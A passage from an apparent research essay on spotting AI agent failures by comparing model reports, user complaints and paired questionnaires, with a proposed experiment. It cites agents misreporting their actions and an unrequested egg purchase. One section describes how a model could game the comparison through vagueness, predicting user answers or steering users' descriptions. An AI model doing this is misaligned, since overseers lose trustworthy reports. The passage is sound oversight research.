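The questionnaire is worth the effort only if it finds failures that easier methods miss. One alternative is to check the model's report against the record, as FaithDetector does. Another is to review every conversation in which the user complains or the model reports a fault of its own. The three methods would do best on different cases.

| Case | Report checked against record | Complaint or admission | Questionnaire |
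|---|---|---|---|
| The customer means "morning" but types only "Friday", and gets an evening seat | Misses it | Misses it until she checks the time | Finds it |
| She types "morning" and gets an evening seat | Misses it, unless the check includes her request | Misses it until she checks the time | Finds it |
| An agent reports choosing July 4th but selects July 9th | Finds it | Finds it only if the user notices | Misses it if both answer "July 4th" |
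| A user asks an agent to find cheap eggs, and it buys a dozen | Misses it if the report mentions the purchase | Finds it if the user objects | Finds it |
| The customer and the assistant both misread her manager's "next Friday" | Misses it | Misses it until the manager objects | Misses it |

The date and egg cases are real. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an agent whose list of actions included a click on July 4th while its screenshot showed July 9th selected. Such mismatches were the most frequent agent error in that study, and comparing the list with the screen is enough to find them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes the egg purchase, which OpenAI's agent Operator made.

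Checking reports against the record also requires no effort from users, and an overseer can do it for every conversation. Its weakness is that a person or a model must judge what the log supports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't place, and coded 99 of these by hand. They found support in the log for 36 of the 99, while the model found it for 66, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. FaithDetector, which runs on a much stronger model, did far better, so this weakness may matter less as models improve.

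Agents' reports in the same study also mentioned only about one action in eleven, so checking every claim perfectly would reveal little about the rest. The questionnaire doesn't solve this problem, because users usually know less about the omitted steps than the agent does. In Wu and colleagues' study of finished tasks, one fault was a missing connection between two steps, which was hard to detect from the final output. A user who had seen only that output would have had nothing to report.

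Waiting for complaints or admissions is cheaper still, but it fails for the airline customer, who has no reason to complain yet.

A judge that compares the request with the final state, like the supervisor in *GAUGE*, would catch the evening booking if the customer had typed "morning". The questionnaire therefore has its clearest advantage over such a judge when the user never wrote the requirement down.

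For those, the overseer may not need the model's answers. The airline could ask the customer when she thinks her flight leaves and compare her answer with the database. That would catch the evening booking and also the July 9th mistake that both accounts shared. The model's answers are more useful when no single database entry settles the matter. If an agent has edited 40 files, a reviewer can use its description of what it delivered to decide where to look, and its description of the request may show why the agent went wrong.

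### Getting answers from users

Most users won't want to fill in a form after every conversation. Su, Gašić and colleagues noted that real users are often unwilling to prolong a call to give feedback. Some users will also struggle to answer the question about delivery. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes users who had trouble telling whether a task was complete and where the result was.

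The number of failures this comparison reveals depends heavily on how many users respond. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, neither the model nor the user flagged a problem in 886, of which 126 were failures and 760 were sound. Suppose the two forms conflict in 30% of those failures and 5% of the sound conversations. Reading the 76 conversations with conflicts would uncover 38 failures, compared with about 11 in 76 chosen at random. If only a tenth of users answered, and they were typical, the conflicts would uncover about four. Users who answer are unlikely to be typical, so the overseer would do better to put real effort into questioning a small random sample, along with people whose tasks involve money, travel or deleted data.

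Having another model fill in the user's form wouldn't help much. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' scores with users' own ratings of individual replies. Without information about the user, the scores' correlations with the ratings were only 0.13 to 0.21. With a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences, the correlation rose to 0.36. A model could copy the typed request onto the form, but the airline customer's form would still say "Friday".

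The form asks what the user wanted by the end of the conversation because goals can change along the way. This could prevent some false alarms. In the 138 runs where the simulated user asked the agent to stop early, the fixed check counted a failure because nothing had been submitted. On the form, both sides would say that the user had asked for a draft and received one.

But questions can also bring out new requirements. When Li, Cao and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask the user at least one question before acting, it completed 47.2% of the website-changing tasks in their original wording, down from 58.3%. The simulated users had added constraints in their answers that weren't in the instructions. A real customer might decide, when asked, that she had wanted an aisle seat all along. The reviewer should note when each requirement first appeared and not blame the assistant for missing one that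 first appeared on the form.

Users may also misremember, or lie. A customer who regrets choosing the evening flight could try to avoid a change fee by saying she had asked for the morning one. False reports do less damage if the airline treats the form only as a reason to check the record, and it could remove the incentive to lie by keeping the answers separate from refund decisions. Neither measure helps when the dispute is about a wish the customer never stated. Someone could submit many false forms to waste reviewers' time, so reviewers would need to investigate a sudden rise in conflicts from a few customer accounts before blaming the model.

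The timing of the questions affects the answers. In the live robot pilot, the model's average strangeness rating was 1.00 point below the participants' during the conversations and 2.25 points below afterwards. In *PersonaCUABench*, the share of the 800 failed runs that simulated users judged done fell from 56% to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. Seeing the evidence made their judgments less accurate where the agent had correctly stopped early. In those cases the share fell from 62% to 7%, because the users still had the original instruction, which called for a submission.

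The overseer could therefore ask the user for their account when the work arrives, before they read the model's report, and again after they have used the result. It should save a copy of the relevant data each time. Otherwise a later change to the flight schedule could look like an error in one of the accounts.

### Privacy

The questionnaire collects information that the user may have chosen to leave out. The airline customer, for example, might explain that she needs a morning flight to reach a hospital appointment. A conflict also gives a reviewer a reason to open the conversation, which may contain far more than the disputed fact, including details about other people.

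The overseer can limit this by asking for the departure time but not the reason, and by showing reviewers only the part of the record that bears on the conflict. Software could compare the forms and delete those that match, but someone has to read some matching pairs to find out how many contain a shared mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small random sample of them for a fixed period and tell users about it before they answer.

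### Models that learn to agree

The comparison would become less useful if developers trained models to avoid conflicts between the two accounts. A model can avoid them by serving users better, but also by predicting what the user will write and giving the same answer. It might also write so vaguely that nothing conflicts, for example "Friday's flight" instead of "the 18:40 flight". It could even repeat a favourable description during the conversation until the user adopts it.

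Developers could cause the same problem without training on the forms by releasing whichever version of a model has the fewest conflicts, as with satisfaction ratings. The old matching rule was safer in this respect because the assistant gave no verdict that it could adjust to match the caller's.

One defence is to treat a vague answer as a failure to answer and review the conversation, as developers would for a conflict. Another is to reward the model, if at all, only for answers that the record confirms, whatever the user wrote. The record can't settle every claim, so developers should also keep some forms out of both training and model selection.

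### An experiment

A fair test needs a record of what users want that doesn't rely on either account. Researchers could recruit 2,000 people with real errands, such as changing a booking or preparing a spreadsheet, and have them privately write down what they want before they start. If the errand is for someone else, that person would write the goal. This would give researchers the information that the telephone researchers lacked for real customers.

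Writing down a goal may make people's requests clearer than usual, so a separate group should start without writing one. Another group should receive no questionnaire, to show whether the questions change how often people complain.

After each conversation, the researchers would question the model and the user separately. They would then apply five methods to the same conversations:

- checking the model's report against the record
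- looking for a complaint from the user or an admission from the model
- comparing the user's request with the final state
- comparing the user's form with the record
- comparing the two forms with each other

Reviewers would judge the flagged conversations without knowing which method had flagged them. They would see the written goal, any later change to it, and the final state, but neither form. A week later, the researchers would ask the users whether the result had worked.

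Flagging more conversations will always find more failures, so every method should get the same number of reviews, say 200. For each rival, the measure would be:

gain = failures found by splitting the reviews between the rival and the two-form comparison − failures found by giving the rival all of them

If comparing the two forms found more failures than the first three methods, questioning users would be worthwhile, provided the extra failures justified the users' time. If it found no more than checking the user's form against the record, the model's form would be unnecessary for finding failures, though it might still help explain them.

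Reviewers should also judge a random sample of 300 conversations in which the two forms agreed. If they found 42 failures, the failure rate among all agreeing pairs would probably be between 10% and 18%. If they found none, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. Some of the failures in agreeing pairs would be shared mistakes like the misread "next Friday".

The researchers could then train a copy of the model to reduce conflicts and repeat the experiment. If conflicts became rarer but failures became more common among the agreeing pairs, the copy would have learned to match users' answers without doing better work.
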